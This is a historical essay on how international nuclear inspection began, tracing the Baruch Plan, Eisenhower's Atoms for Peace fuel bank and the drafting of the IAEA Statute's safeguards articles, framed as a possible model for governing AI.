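# Atoms for Peace and the International Atomic Energy Agency: how nuclear inspection began weak and grew, and what that suggests for AI

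## Nuclear materials, safeguards and the failure of control before 1953

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body that checks whether countries are using their civilian nuclear plants and materials to make weapons. It opened in Vienna in 1957, four years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations. It had broad powers of inspection on paper but almost nothing to inspect. A general duty to inspect came only with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force from 1970, and the model agreement the agency drew up for it in 1971. Some people who want an international body for advanced artificial intelligence take the IAEA as their model, so its slow start matters for AI policy too. That start is hard to understand without some physics and the history of a much more ambitious plan that had already failed.

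### One fuel cycle for electricity and bombs

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element whose nuclei differ slightly in weight. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor holds this chain reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat. In a bomb, the reaction has to multiply so fast that much of the material splits before the explosion blows it apart. Natural uranium cannot do that because it contains far too much uranium-238.

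Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, over a great many steps that each make a small difference. Most power reactors now run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer something near 90 per cent. The same kind of plant can produce both, which makes it hard to allow reactor fuel and forbid weapons material. Enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent also takes well over half of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

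The other route to a bomb is to make plutonium in a reactor. Uranium-238 does not split easily, but it absorbs neutrons, and after two radioactive decays it becomes plutonium-239, which hardly exists in nature and works very well as an explosive. Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium, whether or not the owner wants it. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. The same reprocessing plant can supply plutonium for an electricity company's fresh fuel or a government's warheads. The Hiroshima bomb used highly enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, so both routes had worked by August 1945.

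The nuclear fuel cycle runs from the mine through enrichment and the reactor to reprocessing. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that peaceful and military development are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". The political difficulty is that a government can go a long way towards a bomb by doing only what a power company would also do.

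*Source material* is natural uranium, depleted uranium (what remains after enrichment) and thorium, a heavy metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction alone but yields a bomb material when irradiated in a reactor. *Fissile material* is material that can sustain a fast chain reaction, chiefly plutonium and uranium enriched in uranium-235. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, uses the near-equivalent term "special fissionable material". *Diversion* means taking nuclear material from a declared peaceful use for weapons or an unknown purpose. *Safeguards* are the accounting, reports and inspections by which an outside body checks that nobody is using nuclear material or plant for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors do not guard the material and cannot stop a government that has decided to divert it, but they offer a fair chance that others will find out in time to act.

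The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a first bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing 20 per cent or more uranium-235). An enrichment plant would need at least three and a half tonnes of natural uranium to produce that 25 kg, and in practice much more, because no plant extracts all the uranium-235. The agency adopted these figures later as working conventions, so the negotiators of the 1940s and 1950s did not have them.

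### The case against relying on inspection

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic atomic science with other countries once "enforceable safeguards" existed against its use for destruction. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) counts this as the first public proposal of safeguards. In December the Soviet Union agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), on condition that it answer to the Security Council, where each of the five great powers held a veto. The General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946 and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect states that kept their promises from those that did not.

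The US government now needed a position, and a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, handed the work to five consultants. They were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power and dam-building agency; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb; and three company executives. Their March 1946 report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Like most people, they first tried to design a system of inspection, but they gave it up as the main safeguard.

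Barnard and colleagues concluded unanimously that there was no prospect of security in a system where governments promised not to build bombs but kept their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors, with international inspectors checking on them. Inspectors would have to cover every stage from ore to weapon, since no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also have to know as much as the operators, or they would miss a plant built on a principle they had never heard of. The group cited an estimate, without showing how it was calculated, that a single diffusion plant (the main type of enrichment plant at the time) would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as meters and ledgers. It argued that good scientists would not take such jobs, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and that the host country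 would resent foreigners asking questions in its factories.

They relied most on an argument about rivalry. If nations competed for uranium and for plants that could quickly be converted to making weapons, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to cheat first. Inspection would then have to work in the conditions most likely to make it fail. Because this argument is about politics, better instruments would not answer it.

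The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and do all the mining. It would also run the enrichment plants, the plutonium-producing reactors and the reprocessing plants, and it alone would carry out research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies would keep the activities the consultants considered safe, under licence and light inspection. These were radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which was fissile material mixed with something that made it unsuitable for a bomb until a sizeable plant had removed it. The safe reactors would depend on the Authority's plants for fuel. The consultants reckoned that for every kilowatt from a safe reactor the Authority would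 have to generate about one kilowatt itself, so an international monopoly would have produced roughly half of the world's atomic power.

The scheme is attractive because it simplifies inspection. Under international ownership, any uranium mine outside the agency's control is a violation, so inspectors do not have to discover what the owners mean to do with the ore, as they would under a system of national plants. The consultants still called inspection vital, but limited it to looking for prohibited operations. They also thought that an agency that did its own research and engineering would attract better staff and recognise new dangers sooner than a police force could.

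Two of the plan's technical assumptions were weaker than they looked. The first was that workable uranium occurred only in special geological settings. Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that prospectors later found it in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. The second, that denaturing would work, was even weaker, as the consultants themselves conceded that better bomb design might one day defeat it.

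The plan also left open when the United States would give anything up. The country would release information and hand over plants in stages, and Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier with a high standing in Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want merely to present a report others had written, and he changed it. His speech to the UNAEC on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority and its control of dangerous plants, but replaced ownership of mines with the looser term "dominion" over uranium and thorium. Wu traces this change to doubts within Baruch's team and to mining executives who had lobbied him against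 international ownership. Baruch also told the delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing.

Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance by the treaty, for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. He wanted no great power to be able to veto them. He estimated that a government that seized an international plant might have a bomb within twelve months, and perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate in the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place.

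Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out a system of control. At the time, only the United States had atomic weapons. Gromyko defended the veto from the start. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because it would let a foreign body interfere in a state's internal economic life, and he said that inspection on Baruch's terms was incompatible with national sovereignty.

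Soviet records make it hard to blame the failure on Baruch's attack on the veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on cables from Stalin's files, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, following the talks closely and adjusting their position. In October 1946 Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The same month, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. He may still not have wanted a treaty. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. That is one man's recollection, but it is consistent with Stalin's spending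 at the time.

The Soviet Union would not have been the only objector. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Fischer doubts that many other governments would have accepted such a transfer of power. He helped to negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then worked for the agency for some 25 years, so he had seen at first hand that governments would tolerate much less than this.

On 30 December 1946, the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Gromyko again objected to losing the veto (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). The Security Council, where he could use that veto, sent the matter back for more work.

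In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system in which governments would keep their own nuclear plants, report on them and admit inspectors periodically. Fischer points out that this resembled what states accepted twenty years later in the NPT, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Western majority rejected it as inadequate. Wu records their complaint that the scheme was little more than bookkeeping and practically ignored secret plants. The complaint was fair, and it would also have applied to the 1971 system. But in 1947 diplomats still judged every offer by whether it would abolish the bomb, and by that standard periodic visits to declared plants were worth very little.

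The commission's second report, in September 1947, set out the ownership scheme in detail, down to the rules for search warrants, while the Soviet Union continued to reject its basic principles. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted deadlock. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949 and later replaced the commission with a general Disarmament Commission.

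### The position in 1953

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Some American officials had expected it to take as long as twenty years. Britain followed in October 1952.

While the UNAEC was still debating Baruch's plan, the US Congress chose to keep nuclear knowledge inside the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, barred officials from exchanging information on even the industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until effective international safeguards existed. The law shut out Britain, the wartime partner, which built its own bomb anyway. The United States, Britain and Canada also tried to monopolize uranium, and according to Fischer, they bought almost all of the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc for several years.

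Neither secrecy nor buying up uranium stopped other countries from building reactors. Canada was running a large research reactor. Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the wartime bomb project, started up a joint reactor at Kjeller in 1951 and showed that they could produce plutonium. Britain and the Soviet Union were working on their first nuclear power stations, and American companies had begun to worry about losing foreign sales to the British and the Canadians.

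Abolition had meanwhile become very hard to verify. In 1952 the United States had about 1,200 warheads and the Soviet Union about 50, by Fischer's figures, and no inspector could have ruled out with much confidence a hidden stock of bombs or fissile material on either side. Eisenhower took office in January 1953, and Stalin died in March. In December Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal than Baruch's, under which governments with fissile material would give some of it to an international agency for other countries to use peacefully.

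## Eisenhower's plan for a bank of nuclear material

Eisenhower proposed the bank to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in his speech *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953). "The governments principally involved", which he said included the Soviet Union, would give uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would keep the material in a "bank" that scientists would make safe against surprise seizure, and would allocate it for peaceful uses such as agriculture, medicine and especially electricity for parts of the world that were short of it.

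The bank was meant to help control arms. Governments could not make bombs from uranium they had deposited, so their military stocks would shrink if they kept contributing. After seven years of failure over Baruch's plan, the main attraction was that governments would not first have to agree on how many bombs each side had, or let inspectors look for them, because the agency would only have to measure what arrived. Eisenhower admitted that the first contributions would be small, but said the plan could go ahead "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

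Thirty years after the agency opened, Fischer described in *Looking back* how the process would have ended. The two powers would have drawn down their stocks until neither had enough for a surprise "knock-out" blow, and at some point they would have stopped producing new fissile material, with the agency monitoring the freeze. The freeze was essential, but Eisenhower left it out of the speech. A government that deposits 50 kg and makes 500 kg in the same year has more than it started with, and nobody outside will know unless someone inspects its plants. Robert Bowie, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, saw the gap within three weeks. Bowie (1953) wrote in *Atomic Control Plan* that complete control would have to cover the production of atomic material, including secret production, as well as its storage and use. The bank covered only the storage of material that governments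 chose to hand over.

The plan also postponed the problem of inspection. Once the agency had passed material to a user, someone would have to check that the user was not making a bomb with it. Eisenhower did not mention safeguards explicitly, but the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a background paper for the 1956 conference on the Statute, described the need for them as "at least implicit". Inspection would therefore fall on the countries that received material, and not on the countries that gave it, which had all the bombs.

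### How the speech came about

The speech grew out of a plan to warn the American public about the Soviet nuclear threat. In April 1952 the Truman administration had appointed a panel under Robert Oppenheimer to advise on nuclear policy. Its members feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough bombs and bombers to destroy 100 key industrial targets in the United States. They urged the president to tell Americans about this danger and to seek a limit on both arsenals that would leave neither side vulnerable to a sudden, crippling attack. Officials called the publicity effort Operation Candor. According to Fischer, the first drafts by C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's chief speech writer, were so bleak that it seemed essential to add some hope.

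The hopeful proposal came from Eisenhower himself. In a passage of his memoirs that Hall's *The Agency Loses Its Initiator* reprinted after Eisenhower's death, he recalled that one day he "hit upon the idea" of the United States and the Soviet Union physically donating nuclear material to a common fund. He mentioned it in September 1953 to Robert Cutler, his national security assistant. Within minutes Cutler was writing to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, to ask what would happen if each country turned over "X kilograms" to the United Nations.

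Strauss replied on 17 September that the idea deserved study but was impractical for the time being, because the United States knew too little about Soviet stocks and production (listed by the Eisenhower Foundation as *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, 1953). This was a serious objection, because a contribution reveals little about disarmament unless the other side knows how much material is left. Nobody answered it.

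Strauss worked on the plan all the same, and suggested storing the uranium diluted and in solution to make it hard to steal. The project got its code name, "Wheaties", because he and Jackson met over breakfast at a Washington club. Few others took part. Hall, who then ran international affairs at Strauss's commission, says that neither he nor Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, advised on the speech. Eisenhower took the draft to a meeting with the British and French leaders in Bermuda, where he changed two phrases that Churchill and his advisers found too belligerent. He was still revising it on the flight to New York, and had the pilot circle the city for half an hour while his secretary finished typing.

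### What its authors wanted

Eisenhower seems to have been sincere about reducing the nuclear danger, though he did not intend to give up nuclear weapons soon. He told Strauss that his chief concern was to find "some new approach to the disarming of atomic energy". On 31 December 1953 he wrote to Jackson that total disarmament was largely unrealistic, because the Soviet Union would never accept the strict inspection that disarmament would require. In the same memorandum, which the Eisenhower Foundation catalogues as *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*, he worried that nuclear weapons favoured a country willing to strike first by surprise, a danger the bank would have reduced if it had grown large enough.

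Other evidence suggests the opposite. Three days before the speech, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's account of the Bermuda talks, Eisenhower told Churchill that people increasingly regarded nuclear weapons as part of conventional armament. He told the General Assembly much the same. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, was about to announce that the United States would answer even a non-nuclear attack on its allies with "massive retaliation".

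Propaganda is the best documented motive for the proposal. Eisenhower called Jackson his principal adviser on "Propaganda" (the quotation marks are Eisenhower's). When State Department officials listed the purposes the proposal had served, they began with its effect on world opinion, where it had helped to counter a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons. A year after the speech, the United States set aside a first 100 kg of nuclear material for the agency, which did not yet exist. Officials reported in the Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) that the government was already exploiting this "in the information field" as proof of its good intentions. The board's staff also kept a calendar of political, weapons and peaceful events to help them time their releases. This does not prove that the offer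 was cynical, since governments also advertise what they believe in, but it may explain why the announcements came so long before the arrangements.

The evidence for a commercial motive is thinner. In November 1953, a month before the speech, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) discussed a new government project to build a power reactor in its newsletter. It attributed the change of policy partly to industry's desire for more freedom to exploit the atom, and said that progress in atomic power abroad, particularly in Britain, had probably contributed too. American officials were thinking about leadership in reactors that autumn, but Eisenhower does not mention exports in his account of the drafting. The commercial interest is clearer in the supply agreements that the United States began to sign in 1955.

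### Molotov's objection

The Soviet government replied before the end of December, and Jackson told Eisenhower that the reply "has put the ball in our court". The Soviets were willing to talk, but chiefly about their own proposal for an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons. In January 1954 they asked that meetings alternate between the agency and the promise. The Americans would not make the promise because they regarded the threat of nuclear weapons as the West's strongest defence.

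Molotov handed Dulles a fuller answer in Geneva on 27 April. According to the State Department's summary, the Soviet government argued that the small amounts of material governments might give the agency would not reduce the amount going into weapons, though the world might wrongly think they did. It also argued that generating atomic power on an industrial scale produces weapon material as a by-product, so an agency that promoted atomic power would increase the supply of that material without limit.

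The second point was correct about the physics. Gerard Smith, an American official who later led the US delegation to the first strategic arms talks, recalled having to explain to a doubtful Dulles that Molotov had been better informed than Dulles was. The Soviets then asked how the United States proposed to stop the spread of weapon material. Smith wrote that the best reply the Americans could give was that "ways could be found". They had no system of safeguards in mind, and the agency did not have a working one until several years after it opened.

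The Americans conceded Molotov's first point. In May and July 1954 they replied that they had never intended the agency to control atomic weapons. They called it a modest start on cooperation, which might improve the atmosphere for later disarmament talks. In September Dulles told the General Assembly that the plan's first steps would not affect Soviet military capability. By 3 November the official American position was that the proposal was "not a disarmament plan", although eleven months earlier Eisenhower had listed reducing the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles among its aims.

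### From bank to clearing house, and partly back

The United States had little reason to lock up its own uranium in an international store if the Soviet Union was not going to contribute. On 5 November 1954 Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the agency might do better as a "clearing-house for requests" than as a keeper of fissile material. A country that wanted reactor fuel would apply to the agency, which would find a government willing to supply it directly. Suppliers would keep their stock until someone needed it, so no material would accumulate under international control and the plan would lose its link with disarmament.

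The first British and American drafts of the Statute followed this model. By March 1955 the Americans, British and Canadians had a text that allowed for both a broker and a bank, and in April the United States again invited the Soviet Union to help create an international pool. The Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations on 18 July and offered 50 kg of fissile material. But State Department officials noticed that Moscow seemed to prefer the clearing house, with suppliers delivering directly to users and each user responsible for looking after what it received. In October Moscow appeared to change its mind and accept an agency that would hold material and control its use. The officials thought an August meeting of safeguards experts in Geneva might have influenced the change.

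The Statute of 1956 therefore still provided for the bank. The agency could not refuse fissile material that a member offered, and it had to set up storage "as soon as practicable". Fischer mentions "long-forgotten clauses" that allowed the agency to recruit guards.

### What the pledges were worth

Three nuclear powers promised material to the agency. Fischer gives the amounts as 5,000 kg of uranium-235 from the United States, 50 kg from the Soviet Union and 20 kg from Britain. These weights exclude the uranium-238 mixed with it. The United States also promised to match whatever the others gave, which would have added 70 kg.

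At 25 kg to a significant quantity, the American pledge comes to 200 significant quantities, the Soviet pledge to two, and the British pledge to less than one. This count overstates the pledges, because the 25 kg figure applies only to highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union offered uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, and observers assumed that most of the American material would be low-enriched too. Nobody can make a practical bomb from such uranium without enriching it further, so the IAEA counts 75 kg of uranium-235 in that form as one significant quantity.

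| Government | Uranium-235 pledged | Significant quantities at 25 kg (highly enriched) | Significant quantities at 75 kg (low-enriched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 kg | 200 | about 67 |
| Soviet Union | 50 kg | 2 | about 0.7 |
| Britain | 20 kg | 0.8 | about 0.3 |

The US arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, or by about 42 warheads a week. If each warhead is taken as one significant quantity, the whole American pledge, on the generous count, equals less than five weeks of that growth. The Soviet arsenal grew from 50 to 1,700 warheads, and the Soviet pledge equals about three and a half days of growth. The comparison is crude, because an experienced weapons laboratory may need less than a significant quantity for each bomb, many warheads also contain plutonium, and low-enriched uranium uses up enrichment work that could have gone into weapons. But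 no reasonable correction would make these pledges large enough to count as disarmament.

The Soviet Union also had more to lose from equal contributions. If each side had given up the material for 25 warheads in 1952, the Soviet Union would have lost half of its arsenal and the United States about 2 per cent. Eisenhower had left the ratio of contributions to private talks, but a fair ratio would have depended on knowing the size of both stocks, the information Strauss had said was missing. Even a much larger bank would soon have become ineffective, because within about ten years highly enriched uranium was no longer scarce enough to hold back the arms race.

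### Why the uranium stayed at home

Almost none of the pledged material ever went to the agency in Vienna. Under the Statute, a member told the agency how much it was prepared to make available and kept the material until the agency asked for delivery. The agency had little reason to ask before it had a customer, and customers were rare. Competitive nuclear power was still years away in 1957, although Eisenhower had told the General Assembly that atomic power was "here—now—today". There was also a glut of nuclear material, which he had presumed would be scarce. Fischer doubts that the agency's stores would have had much business even if it had built them.

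The few customers usually bought elsewhere. Many members of the US Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly, under American inspection, because Congress could then decide who got the uranium and keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies. Buyers found it simpler, and no more expensive, to deal with the manufacturer. Some governments asked the agency to act as the formal supplier because they did not want to appear to be buying from the real one. Mexico and Yugoslavia did this for power reactors. Even then, the reactor and its fuel came straight from the manufacturer, and the agency handled only the paperwork.

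### A technical fix

Fischer calls the bank a "technical fix". In his view, no scheme for siphoning off uranium could make the two powers cut their arsenals before they had made the political decision to do so. The pledges, the warhead figures and later events support his view. In the 1990s the United States began to place surplus fissile material under IAEA supervision, much as Eisenhower had imagined, but by then the Cold War was over and the United States had already decided to shrink its arsenal. The agency's task was to confirm that the surplus did not go back into weapons.

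The argument for the bank is that it brought the United States and the Soviet Union into one institution. Eisenhower had listed a new channel for discussion among his aims. The FAS newsletter took a similar view in January 1954, observing that few informed people expected the plan to end the deadlock, but that log jams do not break without movement. Despite his criticism, Fischer regards the agreement to create the agency as part of the first major thaw between the two countries. He also credits both governments with keeping Cold War disputes out of the agency's meetings after 1963.

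That benefit was slow to arrive. In 1958 the agency's Board of Governors met six or seven times, for a week each time, and argued about who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official who visited Vienna, remarked that the Cold War was fiercer there than at the United Nations.

The bank also may not deserve much of the credit. The Soviet Union apparently preferred a clearing house when it joined the talks, and its 50 kg was a token of participation. The United States had told the Soviet Union in May 1954 that the agency would go ahead with or without it, and the prospect of being left out may have mattered more than any hope of smaller stockpiles. An agency without a bank might have brought the two governments together just as well.

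## Negotiating the Statute and its safeguards articles, 1954 to 1957

Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counted 13 documents that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged about the proposed agency between January and September 1954. He was an American diplomat who had worked on the Statute. Most of the argument was about the Soviet demand for a promise not to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments also began to disagree about who would run the agency. In March the Americans sent an outline in which the main contributors of nuclear material would sit on the governing board, perhaps with special voting rights over who received it. In September the Soviet government answered that no state or group of states should have a privileged position. In a note on 29 November it stopped insisting that the promise come first, but by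 then the Americans had decided to start without the Soviet Union.

### From eight governments to twelve

The United States first approached Britain and Canada, its closest partners in atomic matters, and then France. It added Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal because they mined uranium. According to the State Department's history of the talks, American officials knew that this group would be hard to defend at the United Nations because it had no Latin American member and only Australia and South Africa to represent Asia and Africa. The officials considered inviting Brazil and India, but thought that eight governments were already a fairly large group for drafting a text.

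Morehead Patterson, who led the American side, wanted the agency to open soon. He aimed for a constitution of general principles that left the troublesome details for the agency to settle later. American, British and Canadian officials did most of the drafting. Their text allowed for some inspection of the help the agency gave, but did not list inspection among the agency's functions.

In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks, and on 22 August the eight governments sent their draft to all 84 members of the United Nations and its specialised agencies. They had intended other countries simply to sign the finished text. At the General Assembly that autumn, so many governments complained of having no say that the eight promised a full conference. They also invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India to help revise the draft before the conference met.

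The Americans used the interval to work out what they wanted from inspection. They were not sure that inspectors could keep track of the plutonium from all the reactors they were helping other countries to build. Fischer reports that one task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. Officials also discussed "spiking" nuclear material with a gamma-ray emitter to make it easier to monitor, but this proved impractical. Hall, at the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States should give up Atoms for Peace. He thought it should not, because Eisenhower would lose face and suppliers who worried less about diversion would take over the trade.

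Officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the commission then drew up the minimum safeguards they would need before supporting the agency with material. India had asked to delay the next meeting by about a month, and the Americans used the extra time to strengthen their proposals, which India was about to oppose.

The twelve governments met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. James Wadsworth, who had succeeded Patterson, described the result to Dulles in a confidential report (Wadsworth, 1956, *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*). The Soviet delegation had arrived proposing an agency with a capped budget that could handle only token amounts of fissile material. It conceded several points, and its leader, Georgy Zarubin, suggested that everyone vote for the whole text at the end so that the group could announce a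 unanimous result. All twelve voted for it, although India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union had lost several votes on individual provisions by nine to three.

Wadsworth warned Dulles not to read too much into Zarubin's helpfulness. The plan was popular around the world, and joining would commit a government to very little. A member would have to pay a small share of the administrative budget, but it would not have to give any nuclear material, put its own supply agreements under the agency's supervision or "accept any form of inspection".

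### The Board of Governors

The IAEA's founders gave most decisions to a small Board of Governors, whereas in most of the United Nations' specialised agencies a conference of all members has the final say. The Board would write the safeguards rules, approve agreements with individual countries, appoint inspectors and decide whether a country had broken its obligations. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, could reject the Board's budget and send it back with comments, but could not rewrite it.

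The first reason was that a handful of countries would supply nearly all the material and did not want the recipients to outvote them. Patterson also argued that the whole membership could not deal with everyday technical problems. At the 1956 conference, the British delegate added that some decisions could not wait for an annual meeting. Bechhoefer and Stein noted in *Atoms for Peace: The New International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) that the General Conference gained some powers as more governments joined the talks. It won the right to discuss anything within the scope of the Statute and to make recommendations to members, but it did not gain control over inspection.

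Because the Board had so much power, every government wanted a seat. The drafters considered giving more votes to countries that contributed more, but their experts could not find a fair way to compare contributions of different materials. They also considered permanent seats for named countries, but all eight governments in the original group wanted one. The August 1955 draft settled on 16 members: five leading contributors of fissile material and technical help, five producers of source material, and six countries elected by the General Conference.

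India proposed the replacement formula for choosing the Board. It divided the world into eight regions. The outgoing Board would first choose the five members most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of source material, regardless of region. It would then choose the most advanced member in each region that those five did not cover. In 1956 the five were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. That left five regions: Latin America (Brazil, by common understanding), Africa and the Middle East (South Africa), South Asia (India), South East Asia and the Pacific (Australia), and the Far East (Japan). Two more seats would rotate among Belgium, Portugal, Czechoslovakia and Poland as uranium producers, and one would go to a supplier of technical assistance, in practice a Nordic country. The General Conference would elect another ten members, for a total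 of 23.

The ranking by region meant that India did not have to compete with Britain or France for a lasting seat. The wording also suited Australia because it counts uranium production, and Australia has kept its seat with a single research reactor and no nuclear power stations. Fischer points out that the formula refers to atomic technology in general, so in theory a country with only a military programme could qualify.

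India abstained on the formula as a whole, even though it carries India's name. The United States and its partners had insisted on adding a seat for a supplier of technical assistance and one more elected seat, and India objected that the first would give Western Europe too many members. Wadsworth told Dulles that at least 13 of the 23 members could be counted on to work with the United States (the countries he listed come to 14). The Board that would judge whether a country had cheated was therefore likely to have a Western majority. This may help explain why the Americans were content to give it so much authority, and why the Soviet Union had wanted the General Conference to make the final decisions.

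At the New York conference, an amendment to give Africa and the Middle East more seats failed on a tied vote, 26 to 26. The critics were promised that members would consider reviewing the Statute after about five years, but a majority turned out not to want a review.

### What the agency could inspect

Article II of the Statute requires the agency to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". The second requirement applies to help that the agency provides, requests, supervises or controls. A country that made a bomb from its own uranium in its own reactor would not have misused any of that help.

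The delegates did not define "military purpose" and left the Board to decide case by case. France proposed limiting the term to nuclear explosions and the use of radioactive poisons, which would have allowed a country to put an agency-supplied reactor in a submarine. India also supported a narrow definition, but argued that countries with military programmes should get no help at all, because any uranium the agency supplied for their power stations would free their own uranium for weapons. This is a sound objection to any system that inspects only part of a country's nuclear industry.

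Article III.A.5 allows the agency to apply safeguards in three situations. The first is an agency project, in which the agency supplies nuclear material, equipment or services or arranges for another member to do so. The second is an agreement between two or more governments, if the parties ask the agency to inspect it. The third, which the delegates added in New York, is any nuclear activity of a single country that asks for inspection. Article XI sets out how the agency approves a project and requires the country receiving help to sign an agreement that includes safeguards. Article XII contains the inspection powers.

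Joining the agency does not put a country in any of these three situations. Bechhoefer and Stein wrote in 1957, while governments were still ratifying the Statute, that a further step was needed before a state came under inspection. Apart from paying its share of the budget, a member had only a loose duty to share information it thought would be useful to the agency.

The founders hoped that countries would need the agency's help badly enough to accept inspection in return. If a government could buy a reactor elsewhere, or had its own uranium and engineers, the agency had no leverage over it. That turned out to be the usual case, so Article XII had very little to apply to. Fischer writes that the agency approved many projects after 1957 but that few involved significant plants or quantities of material.

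The Statute did not rule out wider safeguards. In a passage that Fischer quotes, Bechhoefer and Stein said the agency could take on universal safeguards "if and when the Great Powers agree". But the countries with the most fissile material were the least likely to ask the agency for help, and in 1956 none of them was offering to open its plants to inspection.

### The powers in Article XII

Article XII was strong where it applied. The American proposals behind it copied the inspection terms that the United States was already writing into its own supply agreements. The agency could review a reactor's design before construction, require the operator to keep records, and call for reports. It could approve the method of reprocessing used fuel and control what happened to the resulting plutonium. It could also send inspectors, chosen after consulting the country concerned, who would have access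 "at all times" to the places, data and people they needed to account for the material.

Bechhoefer and Stein called these inspection powers unprecedented and were surprised that they caused so little argument in New York. The conference did trim them compared with the text agreed in Washington that April, the U.S. State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956).

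| Power | Washington draft, April 1956 | Adopted Statute, October 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the design of a plant | No limit on the agency's reasons for refusing | Only to ensure that the plant serves no military purpose, meets safety standards and can be inspected |
| Approving the method of reprocessing | No limit on the agency's reasons for refusing | Only to prevent diversion and ensure safety |
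| Plutonium recovered from used fuel | The country deposits all of it, except what the agency lets it keep for a specified non-military use | The country keeps what it can use for research or in reactors it has or is building, and deposits the rest |
| Access for inspectors | All places, people and data necessary for the accounts | The same, but only people whose jobs involve safeguarded items; an official of the host country may go along |

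Switzerland proposed both changes to the rules on access, and they passed with no votes against. Officials of the host country could accompany inspectors only without hindering them. The Philippines wanted every team looking for diversion to include one inspector from the Soviet Union and two from the other four leading atomic powers. Sweden objected that no country should have a right to its own representative on an international inspection, and the Philippines did not press for a vote.

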